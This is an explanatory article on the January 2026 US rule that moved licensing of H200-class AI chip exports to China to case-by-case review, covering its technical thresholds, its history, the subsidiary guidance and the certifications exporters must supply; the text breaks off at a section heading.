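# The January 2026 US rule on case-by-case licensing of AI chip exports to China

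## How did the United States control AI chip sales to China before January 2026?

Until January 15, 2026, the US Commerce Department reviewed license applications to export advanced AI chips to users in China and Macau with a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule that took effect that day, replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for exports from the United States of chips below two technical limits, such as the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X. More powerful chips stayed under the old policy.

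### Export licenses and how officials judge them

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most American exports do not need one. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which commercial and "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses) need a license. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these regulations and decides on license applications. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which also allows it to change the rules without first inviting public comment, as it did in January 2026.

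When a company applies for a license, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party to the transaction and any available intelligence. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may also review any application. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has urged BIS to give those departments all relevant information and to consult them before it changes the conditions of a license, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better information sharing would strengthen export controls, report says*, a law firm's summary of the audit.

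In January 2026, BIS changed its license review policy but not the license requirement. The requirement determines whether an exporter needs permission, which depends on the item and the destination, and sometimes on who the buyer is or what the buyer intends to do. The review policy is the standard officials apply to a license application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the license unless the applicant gives them sufficient reason to grant it. Under a presumption of approval, they grant it unless they have sufficient reason to refuse. Case-by-case review carries no presumption and does not guarantee approval. An H200 bound for a Chinese data center needed a license before January 15, 2026, and still needs one.

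The review policy affects how many companies apply. In the January rule, BIS estimated that moving from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review would bring in 100 more applications a year.

### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips need a license, BIS relies mainly on a figure it calls total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) contains the formula:

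TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third to the result, which is the basic step of neural network arithmetic. The 2 follows the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately in datasheets. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied.

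A chip that performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16, or 4,800. One that performs 300 trillion on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP (2 × 300 × 8), so doubling a chip's speed by halving the precision of its numbers doesn't change its TPP. If a chip can work at several precisions, the exporter uses the highest resulting TPP, and if it has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

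TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, but not how fast numbers reach its processor from memory, which can matter more for running AI models. A language model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored in memory chips close to the processor. In the simplest arrangement, the processor reads all the weights to produce each token (a word or piece of a word) and does only a little arithmetic with each weight.

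If a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes and the chip can read 3,500 gigabytes per second from memory, it can read through the weights 50 times a second, so a single user receives at most 50 tokens a second. Doubling the memory speed would raise that limit to 100, but doubling the chip's TPP would not change it. Computing speed matters more when a chip serves many users together, because each reading of the weights then contributes to many answers. It matters even more in training, where the chip processes large batches of text at once.

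Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. The January rule uses the term "total DRAM bandwidth", after the common type of memory chip. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it matters when thousands of them work on one task. Between 2022 and 2025, the government several times changed which of these properties it counted, and much of what Chinese customers could buy depended on that choice.

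### The October 2022 controls

In August 2022, the US government announced restrictions that affected Nvidia's two leading data center chips, the A100 and H100, according to the company's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). The first broad controls on AI chips followed on October 7, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added a general standard to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

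BIS justified the controls by citing China's military modernization. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to improve the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions, and to monitor its own citizens. In the same document, when explaining its limits on American help to Chinese chipmakers, BIS wrote that China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian research and industry to the defense sector, makes it harder to tell which items are destined for a restricted use. This has remained a difficulty for the policy ever since.

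A chip needed a license for China only if it met two conditions. Its computing speed had to reach 4,800 on the measure that BIS later renamed TPP, and it had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Links to volatile memory, such as DRAM, did not count towards the 600, so memory bandwidth did not affect whether a chip needed a license. BIS adopted a presumption of denial for most applications.

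A chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so companies could sell China a chip of any speed without one if its links to other chips were slow enough. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with reduced interconnect bandwidth.

### The October 2023 revision

A year later, BIS concluded that chips below the 2022 limits could be nearly as capable of training AI models as chips above them. It published a revision in October 2023, most of which took effect on November 17. The revision removed interconnect bandwidth as a test, as the National Law Review noted. BIS replaced it with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. BIS also created two tiers of controlled chips.

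| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Without the density test, a buyer could have gotten around the TPP limit by combining many smaller chips. Three chips with a TPP of 1,800 each, for example, offer more computing power than one chip at the 4,800 limit, though each is far below it. If each chip has a die of 300 square millimeters, its performance density is 6, which puts it in the upper tier. On a die of 600 square millimeters, the same TPP gives a density of 3, and the chip falls outside both tiers. Such a chip is large and expensive for the computing power it provides, so stockpiling it is a poor substitute for buying the best chips.

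BIS reviewed license applications for China, Macau and the other countries under US arms embargoes (Country Group D:5) under a presumption of denial. It extended the license requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, out of concern that chips would reach China through them. Applications for those countries generally had a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Because BIS had seen credible reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad, it also asked the cloud industry to comment on possible requirements to check customers' identities. The January 2026 rule later made such checks a condition for Chinese buyers.

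Under the 2023 revision, exporters could notify BIS of a planned shipment to China instead of seeking a license for lower-tier chips and for powerful consumer products such as gaming cards. BIS and the other departments then had 25 calendar days to decide whether to allow the shipment. Exporters could not use this option for the best data center chips. Nvidia lists the A800 and H800 among the products that the 2023 thresholds covered, along with the A100, the H100 and the later B200.

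### The H20: a license requirement and its reversal

Nvidia responded to the new limits as it had to the old ones, by designing a chip, the H20, that stayed below them, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. The thresholds still did not cover memory, and Nvidia took full advantage of this. The H20 calculated more slowly than Nvidia's best chips, but its fast connections to memory made it competitive at inference, the running of finished models, according to a Reuters story on Fidelity's site, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

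The government closed this gap in April 2025 by notifying NVIDIA directly rather than publishing revised thresholds. NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, reports that officials told the company on April 9 that the H20 would need a license for China and the other D:5 countries. The requirement also covered any other chip that reached the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. A chip could now need a license because of its memory bandwidth, even if its TPP was below the published limits. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also applied to AMD's comparable MI308 chip.

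Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China. One policy group thought this had already happened. In a statement that Reuters quoted, it said the Chinese company Tencent had installed H20s at a site for training a large model, probably in violation of US limits on chips for supercomputers. It made a similar allegation about the machine that the AI company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The government's notice, at least as Nvidia described it, named no Chinese company.

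Nvidia first warned that the requirement would lead to charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and later reported a charge of $4.5 billion (NVIDIA, 2025). In the quarter that ended on April 27, it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before the requirement took effect and was unable to ship a further $2.5 billion worth.

Three months later the administration reversed itself and said it would approve licenses for the H20 and the MI308. In August it issued licenses for certain Chinese customers of Nvidia, and officials indicated that they expected the government to receive at least 15 percent of the revenue. The published review policy for China did not change. Nvidia's annual report gives revenue of about $60 million under those licenses, little more than one percent of what the H20 had earned in the few weeks before the April 9 requirement stopped its sales.

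In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule, which would have required licenses for advanced data center chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind and replace the rule, but it had not settled on a general replacement by the time it addressed H200 exports.

### The December 2025 announcement

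On December 8, 2025, President Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social that the United States would allow Nvidia to ship the H200 to "approved customers in China, and other Countries", under unspecified conditions to protect national security. In the post, which survives in a repost as *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25* (2025), he also wrote that "$25%" would go to the United States and complained that the Biden administration had made American companies spend billions of dollars on "degraded" products that nobody wanted.

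Allowing H200 sales went well beyond the H20 decision. Nvidia had weakened the H20 to fit under the limits, whereas the H200 was a standard product well above the 2023 threshold. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) described it as the company's second-best AI chip. The announcement seemed to settle, at least within the administration, a long argument over whether the United States gains more by selling such chips to China and keeping its companies in the lead there, or by withholding them.

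Trump's post did not amend the EAR, so the presumption of denial still applied to the H200. *US to allow Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China, Trump says* (Shakil and Jones, 2025) reported that Trump also said the Commerce Department was finalizing the details and that AMD, Intel and other American companies would receive the same treatment. Treating other companies equally required a technical definition of an H200-class chip, which the post did not include. It also did not specify who would approve the customers or by what criteria, what the security conditions were, or whether quantities would be limited. The National's *US to sell H200 chips to China, Trump says* (2025) reported that the meaning of the 25 percent payment was also unclear.

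BIS issued its rule on January 13, 2026, five weeks after the president's announcement, and supplied most of the details the announcement had lacked. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presents the rule as following from that announcement. The rule replaced the product name with ceilings on TPP and on memory bandwidth, a property BIS had ignored in 2022 and 2023. It also replaced general assurances about security with exporter certifications, independent testing in the United States, and a cap tied to the volume of American sales.

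BIS published no list of approved customers. It barred military users and certain other parties, and left officials to decide the rest case by case. The president's post had mentioned "other Countries", but the new policy covers only exports to users in China and Macau. The payment came through a parallel increase in tariffs on chips within the same performance thresholds, not through the rule itself, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes.

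No American agency could determine whether Chinese companies would buy the chips. Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had "responded positively" to the news, but Beijing had been telling Chinese companies not to use American technology, and Reuters said in December that it was unclear whether the decision would lead to new sales.

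## Which chips and buyers does the rule cover, and which stay blocked?

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its total processing performance (TPP) is less than 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is less than 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The exporter must also send it from the United States to an end user in China or Macau. An H200 for a Chinese company's data center in Shanghai can therefore qualify, but an H200 for the same company's data center in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial.

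### The two limits

A chip is ineligible for case-by-case review if it reaches either of the January 2026 limits, whereas lowering one figure was enough to escape the 2022 controls. For example, a chip with a TPP of 10,000 and a memory bandwidth of 7,000 GB/s stays under the presumption of denial because of its bandwidth, even though its TPP is less than half the limit. Such a chip might be very good for running trained models.

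The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines total DRAM bandwidth as the combined rate at which a chip exchanges data with all of its DRAM chips. This includes high-bandwidth memory, which is in the same package as the processor, and separate memory chips on the circuit board, such as the graphics memory on gaming cards. A chip with 6,000 GB/s to the memory in its package and 700 GB/s to memory on the board has a total of 6,700 GB/s, which exceeds the rule's limit.

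A processor can also use another chip's memory through the links between them. BIS leaves this bandwidth out of the DRAM total if the exporter has already counted it as interconnect bandwidth. Interconnect bandwidth is the two-way transfer rate over all of the chip's inputs and outputs, including the bus to the rest of the computer but excluding traffic with other chips in the same package. The exporter must include in the DRAM total any memory bandwidth it has not counted as interconnect bandwidth.

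BIS set no ceiling on interconnect bandwidth, though the applicant has to report it, along with the amount of memory in the package and the chip's peak power consumption. This is a considerable change from 2022. The H200 exchanges 900 GB/s with other chips over Nvidia's own links, 50% more than the 2022 limit, and a Chinese buyer would get those links at full speed, unlike on the A800 and H800. Performance density also doesn't affect which chips qualify for the new review policy.

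### Which chips pass

The manufacturers' data sheets contain enough information to check individual chips. The speeds they list already include the factor of 2 in the TPP formula, so a chip's TPP is its listed speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length.

Nvidia and AMD often advertise speeds for "sparse" data, in which many of the numbers are zero and the chip skips them, but the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) count only the speed for ordinary, dense data. Nvidia's headline figure for the H200 is 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which would give a TPP of 31,664, well over the limit. The dense speed is half that, 1,979 trillion, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

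The table uses dense speeds at the precision that gives the highest TPP. Nvidia reportedly planned the B30A for China, and the chip's figures are estimates.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 (8-bit) | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 (8-bit) | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
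| Nvidia B30A (estimate) | 7,500 (4-bit) | 30,000 | 4,000 | No, TPP too high |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 (8-bit) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No, both too high |
| AMD MI350X | 9,200 (6-bit) | 55,200 | 8,000 | No, both too high |

The H200 is about a quarter below each limit. The MI325X is only 81 points, or 0.4 percent, below the TPP limit. The memory limit is looser, at about 8 percent above the MI325X. BIS does not explain in the rule how it arrived at a TPP limit of 21,000, but officials appear to have chosen the number to include AMD's chip, in keeping with the president's promise of equal treatment for Nvidia's American competitors.

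The H20, which needed a license only because of the April 2025 notice to Nvidia, passes easily.

The B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200's, exceeds the TPP limit by 71 percent and the memory bandwidth limit by 23 percent. AMD's MI350 series exceeds the TPP limit by even more because its chips handle 6-bit numbers as fast as 4-bit ones. Even at 8 bits, the MI350X would have a TPP of 36,800. The faster MI355X has the same memory bandwidth and a higher TPP.

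### Would a cut-down Blackwell chip qualify?

Press reports in August 2025 described the B30A as a Blackwell chip with one processor die instead of the two in Nvidia's B300, and about half the B300's computing power. Half of the B300's memory bandwidth is about 4,000 GB/s, well under the limit. The B30A's TPP depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. At 8 bits, half a B300 performs about 2,500 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 20,000, which would pass. But Nvidia designed the B300 to be especially fast at 4 bits, where half a B300 performs about 7,500 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 30,000. The higher figure counts, so the B30A exceeds the TPP limit.

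A slightly different chip would pass. The B200 lacks the B300's extra 4-bit speed and has a TPP of 36,000 at either precision, so half a B200 would have a TPP of 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s. Nvidia could presumably get a similar result by slowing down the B30A's 4-bit arithmetic. Such a chip would have a somewhat higher TPP than the H200 but slower memory.

Under BIS's January rule, a Blackwell chip can qualify if it meets the limits on TPP and memory bandwidth and the condition about when it went on sale. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with ordinary graphics memory, meets both limits, with a TPP of roughly 8,000 and a memory bandwidth below 2,000 GB/s, and American customers could buy it in 2025. A statutory ban on Blackwell chips would block this card.

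### Equivalent chips, and chips designed later

In its summary of the rule, BIS describes the eligible products as the H200 "and its equivalents, as well as less advanced chips". It defines equivalence only through the two limits. The manufacturer, the age of the design, the price and the software are all irrelevant, and a chip can count as equivalent to the H200 even if it is better at some tasks. The MI325X, for instance, has a TPP almost a third higher and a quarter more memory bandwidth. (BIS also uses the word "similar" in the supply conditions, but there it refers to chips from a similar manufacturing process, which compete with the exported chips for factory capacity.)

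The summary also requires the chips to be "commercially available in the United States at the time of publication of this rule". Read literally, this would exclude any chip launched after January 15, 2026, even one slower than the H200. Half a B200 would be excluded for the same reason.

The amended regulation doesn't repeat the condition. Neither its paragraph on review policy nor its list of certifications mentions a launch date. The law firm Covington (2026) treats commercial availability as part of the first certification, in which the applicant reports how many units it has shipped to American customers. Under that reading, the chip must be on sale in the United States when the company applies, whether or not it was on sale in January 2026.

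The summary explains what BIS intended, but it did not become part of the EAR. A company could argue that a chip launched in mid-2026, for example, qualifies for the more favorable review under the text that is in the EAR. BIS could respond that the summary shows the policy's purpose, but it might not need to win that argument, because officials reviewing the application case by case may refuse it anyway. The company's argument is therefore a weak basis for spending hundreds of millions of dollars on designing a new chip.

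The volume cap blocks chips made only for China. For each product, the computing power exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received, so a version that nobody in the United States has bought would have an allowance of zero. BIS identifies a product by its specifications, including TPP, both bandwidths, memory capacity and power consumption, and a company that changes the specifications of an existing model must explain the changes to BIS. The earlier controls had given companies a reason to make special versions for China, but under the January rule a company has to sell a chip in the United States before it can sell any in China.

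### Which routes and buyers qualify

A chip that meets both limits qualifies only if it is exported from the United States to an end user located in China or Macau. For export control purposes, China includes Hong Kong (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The review policies for chips that need a license are as follows.

| Transaction | Review policy |
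|---|---|
| From the United States to an end user in China or Macau, chip below both limits, certifications supplied | Case by case |
| The same, but the chip reaches either limit or the certifications are missing | Presumption of denial |
| From Taiwan or another foreign country to an end user in China | Presumption of denial |
| From one user in China to another | Presumption of denial |
| From the United States to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
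| From the United States to Russia, Iran or another embargoed country | Presumption of denial |

The rule covers only exports from the United States, which affects nearly every sale because most of Nvidia's chips are made abroad. Shipping H200s directly from Taiwan to Shanghai would be a reexport, which faces a presumption of denial. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), Nvidia must bring the chips into the United States, pay the 25 percent duty, and export them from there. BIS also requires independent testing at an American laboratory before the chips leave the country.

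Transfers within China face a presumption of denial. If a company in Beijing receives H200s under a license and wants to sell some to another Chinese company, it needs a new license, and the more favorable case-by-case policy does not apply, even though BIS might have approved the second company as a direct customer.

A buyer's eligibility depends on its location. A company that runs a data center in China is an end user in China, whether the company is Chinese or foreign. The presumption of denial remains for companies outside China if they or their ultimate parent companies are headquartered in China. Eligible exports to Chinese companies in China get case-by-case review, because the regulation sets out that policy first and applies the presumption of denial to "all other applications". BIS added that if an application fits more than one policy, "this licensing policy" applies. The phrase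 is clumsy, but it is evidently meant to keep those exports from being subject to the presumption of denial. ArentFox Schiff's account could give the impression that the presumption remains for all Chinese-headquartered companies, wherever they are, but that would exclude almost every customer for whom the administration changed the policy.

The outcome is still odd, because Alibaba has a better chance of a license for H200s in Hangzhou, where American officials have little access, than in Malaysia or Singapore, where they might have more. BIS gives no reason for this in the rule, saying only that it is keeping the existing policy for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China.

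### The matching change to the supercomputer rule

An export can require a license under several parts of the EAR at once. Section 742.6 covers advanced chips based on what they are and where they are going. Section 744.23 covers them based on who will use them and how, including use in supercomputers and use by companies headquartered in China. If BIS had changed the review policy only in section 742.6, an H200 application could have qualified for case-by-case review there but still faced a stricter standard under section 744.23.

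The overlap would have come up often, because a large AI data center can easily qualify as a supercomputer. The EAR define one as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) An H200 can perform up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 1,500 of them are enough, which is a small cluster for a company that trains AI models.

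BIS therefore added a paragraph to section 744.23 that extends case-by-case review to advanced chips that qualify for it under section 742.6. Covington reads this as keeping an otherwise eligible export eligible when the end-use controls also apply. Supercomputers still require a license, and the amendment doesn't cover chips above the limits or military uses.

### The May 2026 guidance on overseas subsidiaries

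The January rule kept a presumption of denial for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. This presumption matters only if suppliers need a license to sell to those subsidiaries, and in the spring of 2026 it emerged that people in the industry, and even in the administration, disagreed about whether they do.

On May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a one-page document, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It confirmed that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country, wherever the company is located. BIS said it was still enforcing this requirement, which it had introduced on November 17, 2023.

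The doubt had come from a reorganization of the regulations. The 2023 subsidiary requirement was in section 744.23 and covered both tiers of advanced chips. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion rule moved the upper tier, which includes the H200 and all the large Blackwell chips, into section 742.6 as part of a worldwide license requirement. BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the worldwide requirement. If the subsidiary requirement for the upper tier was now only a part of it, an exporter could conclude that BIS had stopped enforcing both.

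BIS answered that it had suspended only what the Diffusion rule added, and that the subsidiary requirement was older. The question hardly arose for lower-tier chips because their requirement had stayed in section 744.23 throughout, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Any gap would therefore perversely have freed the stronger chips but not the weaker ones.

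There is good evidence that BIS read the rules this way before May 2026. Its January rule expressly kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, which would have been pointless if nobody needed a license to supply them. In their advice on that rule, Covington and ArentFox Schiff both told clients that the requirement was in force. Covington placed it in section 744.23 of the EAR, though, while BIS's later guidance placed it in section 742.6 for upper-tier chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity. Lawyers Liu interviewed for *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) also considered it more a clarification than a new restriction, although Beijing criticized it.

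Chris McGuire, a former US official, disagreed. In a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026), he wrote that BIS had to issue the statement because it had not been enforcing certain export controls. Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms* reported his view that the subsidiaries' purchases had been legal. An anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened", began circulating in Washington two days before the guidance. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the memo accused the administration of effectively leaving Chinese companies free to obtain the most advanced chips.

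A BIS spokesperson told reporters that the requirements had "been in place since 2023" (Quartz, 2026). But Bloomberg's *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (2026) described a week of argument among officials over whether the government had narrowed its restrictions far more than it intended or had publicly admitted. When Bloomberg's Hawkins asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, an official replied that the agency was reviewing its records. If BIS did tell exporters in writing that they needed no license, its claim of continuous enforcement would be hard to defend, whatever the regulation said.

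Nobody has established how many chips were involved. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin processors and AMD's MI350X might have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year. Tom's Hardware cited a claim of hundreds of thousands of chips. All of these chips exceed the January limits, so if the purchases were anywhere near that scale, Chinese companies could buy better hardware abroad than the rule made available at home.

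BIS also allowed "bona fide operators" of data centers to keep using and servicing the chips they already had, until further notice. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS did not define the term, and says the passage appears to give relief to operators who may have obtained chips contrary to the guidance. That allowance is hard to reconcile with the claim that the requirement had always been clear.

The guidance left other questions open. A joint venture may have owners in several countries, but BIS has not settled whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent company". Its guidance uses the singular in one place and the plural in another. McGuire also warned that Chinese subsidiaries might order their own chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. BIS requires TSMC to do additional checks on orders for AI chips, but according to McGuire, the guidance did not make clear whether BIS was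 enforcing this requirement.

### The November 2026 rule

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion rule, the original source of the confusion. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restated that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere. BIS also added a license requirement for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, but exempted American-headquartered companies if they meet a reporting condition. BIS's summary of the November rule lists no change to the case-by-case policy for H200-class exports to China.

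The rule also covers Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, at one site or across several linked sites. That equals about 760 H200s or 333 B200s. BIS reviews these applications case by case and exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

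A Chinese company that wants to own B200s in Malaysia therefore still faces a presumption of denial. A data center that wants to rent the same chips to that company needs no license under the new control below the threshold, and BIS reviews applications above it case by case. Data centers already providing more than the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of those earlier arrangements contestable. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to submit comments.

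## What must an exporter prove to get a case-by-case review?

An exporter whose chip, route and buyer all qualify must still submit a set of certifications, or officials will review its application under a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists them in paragraph (dd) of supplement no. 2 to part 748 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A few concern facts the exporter knows, such as how many chips it has sold. Most of the others concern what a company in China will do with the chips, and for those the exporter depends largely on what the buyer tells it.

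Suppose an American exporter wants to send 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shenzhen, which will train its own AI models on some of them and rent out the rest. The cloud company is both the end user and the "ultimate consignee", the final recipient on the license. The exporter applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system.

| What BIS requires | Who has the information | Who could check it |
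|---|---|---|
| Chip specifications and number of units shipped to US customers | Exporter | BIS, from data sheets and sales records |
| Enough US supply, and exports within the 50 percent cap | Exporter and chip manufacturer | BIS, from sales records; US customers whose orders are late |
| No military, weapons or listed party | Exporter and buyer | BIS and other departments, from lists and intelligence |
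| Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures | Buyer | BIS, on paper |
| List of remote users tied to eight countries | Buyer | BIS, for the names on the list |
| Limits on remote access and model weights | Buyer and its customers | Hardly anyone outside those companies |
| Physical security | Buyer | BIS, if it can visit |
| Independent test of the chips | Testing lab | BIS, by having another lab repeat the test |

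### The exporter's own figures

The exporter reports five specifications of the H200. BIS limits two of them, total processing performance (TPP) and total DRAM bandwidth. The other three are interconnect bandwidth (about 1,028 gigabytes per second, counting Nvidia's own links and 128 over the bus to the rest of the computer), memory in the chip's package (141 gigabytes), and peak power consumption (up to 700 watts).

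BIS also asks the exporter for the total number of H200s that commercial customers in the United States have received for use there. A distributor or server maker that applied in Nvidia's place would presumably have to get that total from Nvidia.

BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, by any method it considers appropriate. It can realistically do this for specifications and sales, but less realistically for the certification that exports will not delay American orders. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, points out that BIS cannot verify this unless the delayed customers complain and can link the delay to the exports. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China While Privileging Domestic* (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2026) adds that BIS did not specify what "supporting data" would be enough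 to show that supplies could also meet new American orders.

### Military users, weapons work and listed parties

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use or user. No party to the transaction may be on the Entity List or under certain Treasury Department sanctions. The exporter must also confirm that nobody will give these listed or sanctioned parties, or military users, remote access to the chips. Baker McKenzie notes that the certification thus covers remote users as well as the company that receives the hardware.

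An exporter can easily check names against the Entity List, but recognizing a military end user is harder because the EAR's definition covers organizations that support military uses as well as armed forces, national police and intelligence agencies. A private software company could meet that definition because of undisclosed work for the army.

The exporter cannot rely on the buyer's word alone. Many of these restrictions depend on "knowledge", which under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. If the Shenzhen company shares an address with a military research institute, for example, the exporter has a red flag to investigate. Morgan Lewis recommends getting written assurances from buyers, but warns that recent enforcement actions show these assurances are not enough to overcome red flags.

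Paragraph (dd) does not mention the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, so a company on that list can still be an eligible buyer. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that BIS had approved AI chip exports to two listed companies, Alibaba and Tencent. These approvals are hard to reconcile with the law firm Fenwick's summary, *BIS Opens the Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), which says the presumption of denial applies to Chinese-headquartered companies even inside China.

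### The buyer's customers and its data center

The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, which are meant to stop prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely, and submit it to BIS. BIS writes in the rule's preamble that the buyer will employ "rigorous" procedures, but the preamble explains the regulation and is not part of it. The regulation itself sets no standard for the procedures and doesn't specify whether the buyer must find out who owns a customer, which documents it must see or how often it must repeat the checks.

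Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced*, take the requirement to mean that the procedures must be "sufficiently robust" to keep prohibited users out. BIS can apply this standard when it decides on the license, but the exporter can't tell in advance what would meet it. Officials can also judge the procedures only as written, since evidence of whether the cloud company's staff follow them would be mainly in the company's own records.

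BIS's text applies the KYC and physical security duties to every ultimate consignee, even one that uses all its chips itself. Fenwick describes these duties as applying to companies that rent out computing power, known as Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers.

The exporter must also list the intended IaaS users that are located, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent company, in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. It has to get the names from the buyer or another party that knows them. The list might contain a few risky customers for a cloud company in Europe, but it would contain nearly all the customers of the company in Shenzhen, because China is one of the eight places. Mortlock and colleagues suggest that exporters may struggle to get this information.

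Officials can check the names of listed customers against the Entity List and intelligence reports, but being listed does not disqualify a customer. BIS requires the buyer to keep out only prohibited users. Morgan Lewis suggests the buyer might need controls to block logins from the countries on the list, but a Chinese cloud company that did this would shut out its home market.

The length of the list also depends on what counts as IaaS, which paragraph (dd) does not define. A customer that rents H200 servers is clearly included. A customer that pays to query the cloud company's own model would not usually count as an IaaS user, but the preamble refers to IaaS as "including AI model training and inference", and inference could describe what that customer is buying.

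The list covers "intended" users, but a large cloud company gains new customers every day, and paragraph (dd) sets no schedule for updating the list. BIS could require updates as a license condition. Without that requirement, officials may know little about who is using the chips a year after delivery.

BIS again asks only for a description of physical security, and sets no minimum for guards, locks, cameras or counts of the chips. By contrast, the AI Diffusion rule would have allowed advanced AI models to be stored abroad only in data centers that met strict standards for physical security, cybersecurity and personnel, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. To compare the Shenzhen company's description with the actual site, BIS would have to visit it, which would require the Chinese government's cooperation.

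### Conditions on remote access and model weights

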